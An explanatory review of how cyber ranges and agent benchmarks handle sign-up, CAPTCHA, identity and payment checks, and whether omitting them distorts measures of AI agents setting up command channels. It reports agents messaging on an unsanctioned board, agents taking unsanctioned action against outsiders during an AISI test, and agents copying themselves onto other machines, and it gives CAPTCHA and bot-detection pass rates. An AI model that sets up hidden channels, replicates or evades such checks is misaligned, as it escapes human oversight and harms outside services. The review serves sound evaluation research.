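# Sign-up, identity and payment barriers missing from cyber ranges: do they distort results on AI agents' command channels?

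## What do sign-up checks have to do with a command channel in a test range?

A cyber range is a closed network of simulated machines and services where people can attack and defend computer systems without affecting real ones. Organisations use ranges to train staff and test products, and researchers now also place AI agents in them to see what the agents can do on a network without step-by-step guidance. Researchers also test whether several agents can set up a channel to command or coordinate with one another. On the real internet, such a channel often runs through an account on a service that checks who is signing up. Many ranges have no such check, which may distort the results, though it is not obvious in which direction.

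### Agents, ranges and command channels

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in some environment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives two examples: fetching information from a website and clicking a button for a user. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, looked for four properties rather than choosing one definition: the system works with little human oversight, plans how to reach a high-level goal, changes its environment through tools, and handles varied, loosely specified tasks. The practical criteria included at least three uses of a tool without help, and permission to write to a computer as well as read from it. Such software can fill in a web form, which is why sign-up pages matter here.

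The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges to test such agents. An agent receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on the simulated network, and works on it alone over many steps, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Ranges can be large. The eight in *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) resemble company networks and contain 156 internal machines in total. The project's software runs each range in isolation, shows the agent where to enter and resets everything between runs.

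The people who build a range decide what else goes into it. The European Cyber Security Organisation's *Cyber Range Features Checklist* (2025) lists simulated internet, public and third-party services as part of a range. *Cyber Ranges*, a short fact sheet from the US standards institute NIST, is less strict and includes web pages, browsers and email in the simulated internet "as needed by the customer". A range may therefore include a public chat service with its sign-up page, but its builders don't have to provide one.

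A command channel is any path by which one agent or operator sends instructions to other agents or gets reports back from them. The idea comes from computer security. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, uses "command and control" for the ways intruders communicate with machines they have taken over. MITRE's *Web Service* (2020) describes intruders who send commands through a popular website and collect the answers there too, as forum comments, proposed changes to a software project or edits to a shared document.

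Researchers watch for such channels between AI agents because agents that can communicate can divide up work and share discoveries. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another but had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. But a shared message board can also be harmless. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes a page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, where people can add their own agents to a group that coordinates through such a board. A channel is more worrying when the people responsible don't know about it or can't read it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rates open communication as the easiest form of collusion between agents to detect,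 by monitoring the channels they use. That monitoring depends on knowing which channels agents are likely to gain access to.

### From the decision to the first message

Suppose two agents run on separate machines with no direct connection, and one needs to send the other instructions. It chooses a public service, either a shared repository on GitHub, the site where programmers store and jointly edit code, or a chat room on Discord. The checks begin only after this choice, and all of them are sign-up barriers, meaning anything that stands between an agent and a usable account, including controls that can later take the account away.

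**Email confirmation** usually comes first. The service sends a message to the address the newcomer entered and waits for a response. This tests only whether the newcomer controls a working mailbox. Services use it to deter sign-ups with invented addresses and to have a way to reach the account holder. GitHub asks for confirmation during sign-up, and a user who hasn't confirmed cannot create a repository, which is what the agent signed up to do. A mailbox is also an account, so an agent without an email address must pass an email provider's checks before it can complete this one.

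The same form may include a **CAPTCHA**, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. According to *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* in Communications of the ACM, the search engine AltaVista introduced the first one on the web in 1997, which required users to read and type distorted letters. Services use CAPTCHAs to keep automated programs from collecting free email accounts, posting spam or copying content in bulk. Some newer versions show little or no puzzle and score the visitor's behaviour in the background, such as mouse movements and typing. A CAPTCHA is the only one of these sign-up checks that tests directly for automation, since the others require something that a program would first have to obtain.

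**A phone code** is the next step up. The service texts a short code to a number and the newcomer types it in, which tests whether they control that phone line. Discord explains in its *Verification Required FAQ* that confirming an email address or phone number helps to show that the user is not a robot and helps to keep spammers out. Discord will not accept a number that already belongs to another of its accounts, so anyone who wants fifty accounts must get fifty numbers. A user may be asked to verify when trying to enter a room that admits only verified members, or later, if Discord's systems detect unusual activity such as posting faster than a person could.

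**An identity check**, often called KYC for "know your customer", usually asks for an official document and a selfie to test whether a real, named person is behind the account. Services use it to deter fraud and to have somebody to hold responsible. It may never come up on the path followed here, because GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in the version that took effect in April 2026, make even a real name optional on an ordinary free account. Identity checks are more common at banks and payment companies. Communications of the ACM interviewed the computer scientist Ari Juels about a system that ties accounts to official documents. He thought that it could hinder people from creating multiple identities and would make users more accountable, but that it would not ensure that a person, rather than an AI, was using the account afterwards.

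A **payment** check tests whether someone has a working card or other means of paying, and indirectly relies on whatever checks the card's issuer carried out. It also discourages people from opening accounts in bulk, because each one costs money. GitHub requires billing details only for paid accounts, so setting up a small repository would not trigger a payment check, though renting a server probably would.

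Once it has an account, the first agent creates the repository or room and leaves its instructions there. When the second agent finds and reads them, the first message has been received and the channel exists. If the second agent needs its own account to reply, it has to go through all the same checks.

Two more barriers can disrupt a channel after messages start flowing. **A rate limit** caps how many requests or sign-ups a service accepts in a given time, regardless of who the user is. Services use it against spam and overload. Two agents that check for messages every few minutes might never reach the limit, but several hundred sharing one account probably would. **Abuse detection** monitors what an account does and can lead to suspension, which deters people from treating the sign-up checks as a one-time hurdle. GitHub reserves the right to suspend any user at any time, with or without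 cause or notice, so a channel there may stop working a day after its first message.

Services also have rules about who may sign up, which are separate from these checks. GitHub's terms allow only humans to create accounts and limit each person or legal entity to one free account. They also allow a "machine account" for automated tasks if a human sets it up and takes responsibility for what it does. An agent that signed up by itself would break these rules even if it passed every technical check. The rules don't stop an agent that ignores them, but it still has to pass the checks. A test range can leave out either the rules or the checks.

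### Four ways to treat a barrier

People who build a range have four options for each of these barriers. The phone code on a chat service is the example throughout.

| Treatment | What the agent meets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Nothing, although the real service has a check | The range's chat server opens an account for any username and password |
| Mocked | A stand-in that looks like the check but applies a simple rule or passes everyone | The form asks for a phone number, then accepts any six digits as the code |
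| Calibrated | A stand-in set to fail about as often as the real check, and for the same kinds of reason | The form turns away the share of attempts that researchers have recorded on the real service, some of them because the number already belongs to an account |
| Live | The real check on the real service, over the internet | The agent fills in the service's own form, and a text message arrives or does not |

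A test range can lack sign-up checks because of the software it uses, without anyone deciding against realism. GitHub's published sign-up steps do not apply to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that an organisation runs on its own machines, or to people whose employer created their account. A researcher who installs a private code server like this in a range and hands out accounts in advance gets a working repository with no sign-up.

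Mocked and calibrated barriers differ mostly in the source of their pass rate, the share of attempts that get through. The builder of a mocked barrier picks the rate, often 100%. A calibrated barrier takes its rate from a measurement of the real check, which must be recent enough to still be accurate. Live barriers use the real check, so they don't need a chosen or measured rate, but they put real services and people within the agent's reach. In July 2026, agents under test in a range where AISI had allowed open internet access took unsanctioned action against outside people and organisations.

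### Running a channel and getting one

Suppose a range has a private chat server, ready-made accounts and no sign-up, identity or payment barriers, and agents exchange instructions in nine out of ten runs. This result could be read in two quite different ways.

The narrower reading is that agents that already have access to a chat room can use it to find each other, agree on a message format, and act on what they receive. The range's results support this reading well because every run included those steps. Leaving out the entry checks does no harm here and may help, since a team testing whether its monitoring software notices messages between agents has little use for runs that end at a CAPTCHA. Rate limits and suspensions are a partial exception. They affect a channel already in use, so a range without them may make the channel look more reliable than it would be on the real service.

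The missing sign-up checks matter a great deal if the same nine in ten is read more broadly, as a sign of how easily agents would get such a channel in the real world. No run included a sign-up, so the result can't show how often agents would have completed one. The real-world share could be close to nine in ten or close to none.

Security specialists who study human attackers already treat setting up accounts separately from running a command channel. MITRE puts acquiring accounts and other resources in its own stage, which supports later stages such as command and control. MITRE's *Establish Accounts* (2020) adds that this work happens largely where the target organisation can't see it or defend against it. Similarly, the builders of a range modelled on one company's network reproduce what is inside the company, which doesn't include a sign-up page run by someone else.

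Ranges without sign-up barriers may overstate the danger, since they give every agent an account that the real internet might have refused, but they may also understate it. A closed network that leaves out the sign-up page may also leave out most of the internet's routes to a channel, meaning the ways an agent can obtain one: a new account, an existing account, or a service that requires no account. An agent with a single simulated chat server to try has fewer chances than an agent with thousands of real services. If the range does simulate a check, the stand-in can be stricter than the real one. A missing or obviously fake check can also be a realism cue, meaning something in the environment that suggests to the agent that it is, or is not, on the real internet, and an agent may behave differently if it thinks it is in a test.

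The main question is whether, on balance, ranges without these barriers make setting up command channels look easier or harder for agents than it really is, and by how much.

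## How do published evaluations handle sign-up, identity and payment?

Few published evaluations test whether an agent can get an account. Most provide an account or set a task that doesn't need one. A few build imitation services with simple checks of their own. Others run agents on the live web, so their designers have to decide how to handle CAPTCHAs.

### Real services, ready-made accounts

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test on the real internet by the research group METR, then called ARC Evals. The group built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave each the same 12 tasks. An AI would probably have to manage most of these tasks to support and copy itself without human help. A human overseer could step in before an action affected the outside world.

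The services were real and had real sign-up barriers, but the agents seldom faced them. After noticing that agents often failed to create accounts with services such as email providers, the researchers supplied accounts for most of the tasks. Agents received a working cloud account for setting up a language model on a rented server, a telephone service account for making a phone call, and a mailbox and a debit card for a task that involved a deceptive email to a volunteer. People had already dealt with any checks required for these accounts, so the effect on the agent was the same as if the barriers had been omitted.

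Kinniment and colleagues had a sensible reason for this, as they wanted the tasks to measure different abilities. If all 12 tasks had begun with a sign-up, an agent that couldn't register would have failed every one, and an improvement in form-filling could have raised all the scores.

The 48 runs still produced a little evidence about live barriers. In one run, the overseer closed a browsing session that had reached a CAPTCHA, and the agent tried other approaches without completing the task. In another, an agent needed web hosting and tried to register with two providers, using an invented email address although it had a working mailbox. A security check stopped it at the first provider, and at the second it kept clicking the wrong part of the page. Only the failure at the first provider involved a barrier, so counting all failed sign-ups would overstate how effective the checks were. Two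 or three episodes are also too few to give a pass rate, and agents have become far better at using web pages since 2023.

Three of the four agents could also delegate work to helper agents through messages carried by the software that ran them. This gave them a command channel from the start, without signing up for one. The agents often left essential information out of these messages, including account credentials the helper needed.

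### Imitation services in RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, included some of the barriers in a closed environment. To assess whether an AI could copy itself across the internet without help, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues identified the abilities this would require: obtaining money and computing power, extracting the files that make up the model, installing them on new machines and keeping access to those machines. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families.

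AISI's *RepliBench* includes sign-up barriers in its tasks on obtaining money and computing power. In one task family, which AISI's summary describes briefly, the agent registers with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services and completes simulated email and text-message confirmation. In another, it has to submit a fabricated identity document and a matching selfie to a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system. AISI also used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could.

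All of these barriers are simulated. AISI's summary gives no failure rate for the simulated email and text-message steps and doesn't specify whether they ever reject an agent. A high score on this family of tasks could therefore mean that agents can overcome a check, or only that they can fill in a form and copy a code. The summary doesn't mention CAPTCHAs, rate limits or suspensions.

The identity check was much harder for the agents, and every model failed it. AISI took this as a sign that models would face significant barriers to ordinary financial services without a person's help. It also expected scores to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out after the tests. The zero score therefore applies only to models from early 2025. The check was also simple, and the result doesn't show how much stricter real checks are, so a model that passed it might still fail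 at a bank.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. These scores are pass@10, a generous measure that gives the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 6.7%.

Counting the best of ten attempts is reasonable for many computing tasks, since an agent that fails can start again. But a real sign-up service may limit the number of attempts or flag the user after several failures, so the tenth attempt may be less likely to succeed than the first, or may not be possible at all. A pass@10 score on a stand-in that resets after each failure would probably overstate what a persistent agent could achieve on the real service.

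RepliBench also includes a task family on command channels, in which the agent has to build a command-and-control system across a network of machines, following a fixed specification. AISI groups these tasks under keeping access, apart from the sign-up tasks, and the benchmark tests each ability separately instead of running the whole sequence. It can show that a model can register for a service and can run a command channel, but no agent has to register for the service that then carries its commands.

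AISI argued from these separate tests that a model which can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but it did not claim that a model which can do them all would succeed. Mocked barriers work well for this argument as long as they are easier than the real ones, because a model that fails the easier version is likely to fail the real one too. The barrier must also be unavoidable, since an agent with another source of money or machines could fail the identity check and still replicate.

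Scores have since risen. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The report mentions identity checks and buying computing power as examples of what RepliBench tests, but its text doesn't list the 11 evaluations, so it's unclear whether the identity check contributed to the 60%.

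AISI found that models were best at the early stages (obtaining computing power and money) and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. It warned that all the tasks are simplified versions of real actions and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in the real world. But some stages may be simplified more than others. Copying files between two machines is about as hard in a closed environment as on the internet, whereas buying a server is easier in a simulation if the simulated provider accepts every customer. Models may therefore have done better at the early stages partly because the barriers were simulated.

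### Ranges that start after the sign-up

In AISI's corporate-network ranges, by contrast, the agent attacks a simulated company and starts already connected to the network. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones that lead to the theft of sensitive data from a protected internal database. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

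AISI doesn't report how the range handles sign-up, identity or payment checks. It does report that the range has no active defenders and that an agent faces no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. An agent can therefore behave conspicuously and keep its access, as it could on a public service without abuse detection.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a firm that does sensitive research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The agent starts without a login and faces strict internal identity controls, including single sign-on (one login for many systems) and a dedicated workstation for administrators, as well as automated protection on individual machines. These controls separate people who already have an identity in the company from everyone else, whereas a sign-up check screens strangers who want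 a new account. Someone who can defeat one kind of control may be unable to pass the other.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that it ran every evaluation with the internet off, so no agent could have registered with an outside service. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not interrupted. These are striking results for attacks on a hardened network, but they don't show whether either model could open an account.

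Help Net Security adds that the network has no real users, no security team and no cloud identity provider (an outside company that manages logins for its customers). AISI called such a network unusual, because most organisations rely on cloud providers. If the network had a cloud identity provider, an attacker would probably also face rate limits and abuse detection run by that provider rather than the target company.

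Other ranges start even later. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used two ready-made exercises, one modelling a technology company with about 20 machines in seven network segments. Both start after an intruder has broken in and left malicious software behind, because military exercises often start that way. They therefore skip the stage at which the intruder would have obtained any accounts or servers needed for the break-in. The attacker and the defender were each a team of agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The same agent software ran both teams, so the agents presumably didn't need to look for an outside channel to coordinate.

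### Machines supplied by the researchers

Studies of agents that copy themselves between machines also tend to leave out sign-up and payment, because the agent takes over its next machine or already has access to it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working copy of a model there. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%.

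The researchers then set up four machines on three continents and started a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the first. It spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes. At each step, the agent copied its original instructions to the new machine and launched a copy of itself there. Passing on instructions this way counts as a simple command channel, and it needed no account on a public service because it ran entirely over machines the agents had taken over.

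People had obtained those machines from commercial cloud providers before the test began. Air and colleagues put the price of a machine that can run the smaller model at one to two dollars an hour, so cost alone wouldn't stop many agents. An agent renting its own machine would still need an account with the provider and a way to pay.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no rate limiting, intrusion detection or other defences that real systems would have. They suspect that the main difficulty outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. They don't list sign-up barriers among their limitations, which is fair because an agent that breaks into a machine doesn't have to sign up for it. But the 81% doesn't measure how often an agent could get a machine by signing up and paying for one.

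*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) placed its agents on a managed cluster, a pool of machines under shared control, and gave them access to the cluster's resources, so they did not have to break in. While doing ordinary jobs, such as balancing the load on a service, the agents could create copies of themselves. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to do so under operational pressure. Ready-made access is reasonable in a study of whether agents will copy themselves when they can, but it also makes computing power free, which it would not be for an agent with no one to fund it.

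### What web benchmarks do about CAPTCHAs

Agents run into live barriers more often in web-agent benchmarks, which have them look things up or complete tasks on websites, than in cyber ranges. These benchmarks are mostly meant to measure how well an agent uses a page, and a CAPTCHA interferes with that. WebVoyager's designers aimed to exclude websites that trigger CAPTCHAs from their widely used benchmark on live sites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) warns that it is becoming harder to guarantee that a site won't trigger one.

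Later users of WebVoyager have handled CAPTCHAs inconsistently. Agent-E's developers counted them as failures and reported 73.2% success on all 643 tasks. Skyvern 2.0's developers removed eight tasks as invalid and reported 85.8%. *Emergence WebVoyager* lists the treatment of CAPTCHAs as unknown for both Skyvern 2.0 and OpenAI's Operator, which scored 87%. CAPTCHAs may account for some of the gap between these agents, but the published figures don't show how much.

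*Back to Basics* (2026) sets out its rules more fully. The researchers removed nine websites from a benchmark of 300 tasks because the sites blocked their network, which left 280 tasks. They did not remove a site just for having a CAPTCHA at login or sign-up, since a task might not need an account. Their agent is designed not to solve CAPTCHAs, so it cannot get past a sign-up page that has one. The researchers also warn against comparing their scores with scores on the full benchmark. An agent that completes 210 of the 280 tasks scores 75%, but it would score 70% on the original 300 if it failed the 20 removed tasks.

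Payment is the easiest barrier to exclude, because designers can avoid tasks that involve buying things. *CAP* (2026) has 420 tasks across 108 live websites, with the changes and interruptions found on the real web, but no task requires spending real money, using private data tied to an account or sending an email.

### Why designers leave the barriers out

The most serious reason to avoid live sign-ups is that they could harm outsiders. A live sign-up involves a company that hasn't agreed to take part in an experiment, and what the agent does with its new account may affect other people. Kinniment and colleagues intercepted messages to real people and simulated the replies. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, went further in a test of fraud and data leaks that government institutes from several countries ran together. They made every tool synthetic,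 so an agent that tried to send money changed nothing outside the test, though they accepted that this somewhat limited the realism.

AISI has moved in the same direction since its July 2026 incident, in which agents met live barriers. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents' internet access was meant to match the tools of a real attacker, and that AISI has since tightened its controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, one lesson AISI drew is that evaluators should have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

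Law and terms of service further limit evaluators' options. GitHub's humans-only rule would apply to test accounts too. Identity checks are riskier, because submitting a fabricated document to a real bank would be a crime in most countries, and researchers couldn't easily excuse it as a test. AISI therefore had little choice but to use its own checker for its identity task.

Designers also want repeatable tests. Live websites change, and *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that CAPTCHAs interfere with automated evaluation and will probably become more restrictive. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a synthetic web of thousands of simulated sites, which the company built to test the agent in its Chrome browser. Google requires every run to start from an identical baseline, with no side effects from the previous run. A live sign-up can't easily meet this requirement, because a phone number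 used to open an account in one run may fail in the next.

In some of the datasets that Seah and colleagues used, a language model simulated the tools, and its answers varied from run to run. The team wrote fixed versions to compare agents consistently. Writing them by hand is slow, and *WebForge* (2026) argues that no existing browser benchmark combines high realism, repeatability and scale.

These are good reasons to keep agents away from live checks, but not to omit checks altogether. An imitation sign-up page harms nobody and can behave identically in every run, and RepliBench had one in 2025. Designers mainly lack figures for how often real checks block agents. Collecting those figures requires attempting real sign-ups, which raises the same legal and practical problems.

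The table lists how each evaluation treats the barriers, as far as its designers have reported. None of them reports a calibrated barrier.

| Evaluation | Barrier | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Account sign-up | Omitted for most tasks, with accounts supplied; live when an agent tried to register |
| AISI, RepliBench | Email and phone confirmation | Mocked; no failure rate in the summary |
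| AISI, RepliBench | Identity check | Mocked; every model failed |
| AISI, RepliBench | Payment | Mocked where possible |
| AISI, The Last Ones | All | Not reported; agent starts with network access |
| AISI, Zero Energy | All, on outside services | Omitted; internet off |
| AISI, July 2026 evaluation | All, on outside services | Live |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Accounts needed for the break-in | Omitted; exercises start afterwards |
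| Air and colleagues | Sign-up, payment and rate limits | Omitted; machines supplied |
| *Dive into the Agent Matrix* | Sign-up and payment | Omitted; access granted in advance |
| Seah and colleagues | Any outside service | Mocked with hand-written tools |
| Agent-E on WebVoyager | CAPTCHAs and rate limits | Live; counted as failures |
| *Back to Basics* | CAPTCHAs at login or sign-up | Live; agent never solves them |
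| *CAP* | Payment and private accounts | Omitted; no such tasks |

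## How often do real checks stop AI agents, and what does passing them cost?

Among sign-up checks, CAPTCHAs have the most data, including several large benchmarks from 2026. Researchers at Cambridge track the market price of phone codes every day. There is very little data on identity and payment checks. The published numbers also measure different things about a barrier. They include models' scores on puzzles, detectors' verdicts on visits and the prices of phone codes, and only some of these can be used as pass rates.

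### CAPTCHA puzzles

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown by puzzle type, covering eight models and ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA. Each agent clicked, dragged or typed on a web page and saw the result of each action, until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or steps. The researchers wrote the puzzles and the rules for accepting an answer, so the results come from a simulation rather than a real service's checks.

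The table gives success rates as rounded percentages. A "cluttered" page surrounds the puzzle with irrelevant or misleading content, as many real pages do.

| Puzzle | Average of eight models, clean page | Claude Opus 4.6, clean | Claude Opus 4.6, cluttered | GPT-5.4, clean | GPT-5.4, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing distorted text | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Jigsaw alignment | 56 | 98 | 82 | 96 | 100 |
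| Slider alignment | 54 | 98 | 84 | 69 | 100 |
| Logic and arithmetic | 53 | 96 | 95 | 74 | 54 |
| Choosing images by category | 47 | 98 | 86 | 98 | 100 |
| Finding a missing patch | 44 | 98 | 76 | 97 | 100 |
| Clicking objects in a photo in order | 43 | 97 | 84 | 44 | 64 |
| Rearranging a board | 38 | 63 | 48 | 62 | 26 |
| Restoring tiles | 25 | 97 | 100 | 37 | 38 |
| Clicking icons in order | 21 | 56 | 38 | 25 | 22 |
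| All ten | 47 | 90 | 79 | 70 | 70 |

The type of CAPTCHA affects the pass rate about as much as the model does. Distorted text, the oldest kind, rarely stops the leading models, but even the best model failed almost half of the time at clicking icons in the right order. A range that uses a single "CAPTCHA pass rate" would therefore have to specify the type of CAPTCHA.

Clutter lowered Opus 4.6's score from 90.0% to 79.2%, and the average of all eight models from about 47% to 42%. GPT-5.4 looks unaffected overall, but its score rose from 69% to 100% on sliders and fell from 62% to 26% on boards. Clutter shouldn't make a slider easier, so some of these changes probably come from page layout or chance, and the overall averages are safer to use than any one model's score on one puzzle type. Making the puzzles themselves harder had a bigger effect. Opus 4.6 scored 62% on harder versions of five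 puzzle types, compared with about 98% on the ordinary versions.

*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) used 4,000 test puzzles of 20 types. Three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) scored between 49.4% and 69.2%, while two people using the same interface averaged 94.1%. The puzzle types came from *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark on which people averaged 93.3% and every model scored far lower. People's scores were about the same on both, so the newer puzzles are probably not much easier, and the gap between people and models seems to have narrowed.

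A low score can also have a trivial cause. Zhang and colleagues found that a small open model solved only 11.4% of the puzzles, largely because it rarely pressed the submit button. After training on puzzles of the same types, it reached 71.7%. Training an existing model for the task can therefore make a measured pass rate outdated, even without a new generation of models.

Retries make a large difference to whether an agent passes a check. *COGNITION* (December 2025) reported that its models succeeded on a single attempt 42.3% of the time on average, but less than 20% of the time on six puzzle types. If the real service allowed three independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 81% of the time, by the same arithmetic that underlies RepliBench's pass@10 scores. A range designer therefore needs to know how many attempts the real service allows as well as how often one attempt succeeds.

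These benchmarks all use imitation puzzles. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested a real one, Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which asks visitors to pick out images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. GPT-5 did worst mainly because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out. Roundtable sells systems for telling people from bots, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary CAPTCHAs fail. The test was also small, with only 75 trials. If they were split evenly, Claude's 60% means 15 successes out of 25, which is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 77%. The test also ran on Google's demonstration page, which Roundtable acknowledges is technically simpler than a CAPTCHA embedded in another company's site.

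Roundtable's pass rates also depend heavily on what counts as one attempt. Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of trials, but an agent could try several images in each trial. Per image, Sonnet 4.5 solved 47% of static grids, 21% of grids that reload after a click, and none of the grids in which one object spreads over several squares.

### When there is no puzzle to solve

Anyone who solves a puzzle passes it, but newer checks score visitors in the background, based on their browser, device, network address and behaviour. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, with a default cut-off of 0.5, and the website decides what to do with low scores. An agent that can solve every puzzle in the table above could still fail these checks without being shown a puzzle.

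Song and colleagues imitated a small part of this. One version of their test accepted a correct answer only if the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with actually solving the puzzle. On the eight puzzle types tested this way, Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best under this rule, with 45.0%. The researchers wrote their own rules, which were much simpler than a commercial system, so the size of the drop doesn't apply to real services. But the results do show that a model's rank on puzzles is a poor guide to its rank on behavioural checks.

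Score-based checks are also the ones an agent is most likely to meet. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) looked for four major bot-defence products on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found at least one on 35,786 of them. Of the installations they detected, 67% were reCAPTCHA v3, which is score-based. Sign-up pages usually lie deeper in a site, so the true number of sites using these products is higher, and the mix of products on sign-up pages might be different.

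The same researchers then measured live barriers on seven web pages they built themselves. They protected the pages with the real commercial products and kept them online for over eight months before the final tests. Each agent got 20 attempts at each page. Of the six agents tested as sold, only one consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3. Some passed the image puzzles, but none solved the hard puzzles from another supplier, hCaptcha.

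Two agents scored zero on every page. Manus often found the check and tried to complete it, but failed. Perplexity's Comet declined to fill in the login forms at all, over concerns about bypassing authentication. Ousat and colleagues treat this as a safety policy rather than a lack of ability. A different prompt, a different version of the product or a model without the policy could lead to an attempt, so Comet's zero doesn't show how strong the barrier is. In a separate test, Roundtable also found that many agents refused to attempt CAPTCHAs that most of them could solve easily when they tried. Evaluators who record only "did not get through" can't tell refusals from failed attempts.

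An agent with a 10% chance of passing a check would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, so even a genuine result of 0 out of 20 doesn't rule out occasional success.

The results also depended heavily on the set-up. Ousat and colleagues kept the agent and the task the same and changed only the browser environment, and some combinations went from no admissions in 20 trials to 18 or more. A pass rate measured for a model in one environment may therefore be badly wrong for the same model in another.

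Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. They sent six web agents, in 16 combinations of product, model and settings, to websites they had built and protected with different defences. To succeed, an agent had to get into the site and submit a short form.

| Defence | Set-ups that got through, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| A calculation that the visitor's browser must complete | 16 |
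| Cloudflare Turnstile, a background check | 14 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 13 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 10 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA that requires interaction | 4 |
| Prosopo and the calculation, with basic bot-blocking rules | 4 |
| Turnstile and Cloudflare's bot blocking, with the same rules | 10 |

These are counts of set-ups, not attempts, and several set-ups are variants of one product, so "10 out of 16" isn't a 63% pass rate. Two of the six agents passed every check in at least one set-up. Anti-detection settings didn't reliably help, and sometimes made an agent easier to detect.

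The two studies seem to disagree on reCAPTCHA v3. Most set-ups passed it in one, and most agents failed it in the other, but the studies used different products on different networks. Fayolle and colleagues ran many of their tests from university addresses with a good reputation, and think this helped some simple bots avoid Cloudflare's blocking. To calibrate a barrier, the designer would therefore have to decide what sort of network and browser the simulated agent has before choosing a rate.

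Ousat and colleagues found that seven commercial services charged from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs. The services that supported a given product nearly always solved its puzzles, though one succeeded only 58% of the time on the hardest kind. On reCAPTCHA v3, a score-based check, their success ranged from 0 to 63% and averaged 23%. A customer with money can therefore get past a puzzle for less than a cent, but a score-based check remains a real obstacle. The researchers bought these solutions themselves, so the test doesn't show that an agent would find such a service, pay for it or be willing to use it.

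### How reliably can services tell agents from people?

Abuse detection can act long after the sign-up page, so its success depends on whether agents behave differently from people over a whole visit, and at present they do. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven browsing agents and 56 students as they booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum on a purpose-built website. They then trained a classifier on part of the data and tested whether it could identify each visitor.

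The classifier had an F1 score of 0.999 when it used data on typing, scrolling and mouse movement, and 0.82 when it used only technical details of the browser. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 1. Fayolle and colleagues used only technical signals from the network and browser, and concluded that they could tell every agent in their study from a person.

These results may not hold for other tasks, agents or people. When Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task it had not seen in training, the score based on behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser data brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. The classifier had also trained on the same seven agents it had to recognise, and 56 students are a narrow sample of web users. The researchers expect agents to become harder to spot as developers make them behave more like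 people.

The classifier also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance with both kinds of data, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. An agent could finish a short sign-up form before then, so this kind of detection is more likely to close an account or interrupt a channel than to stop the account from being created.

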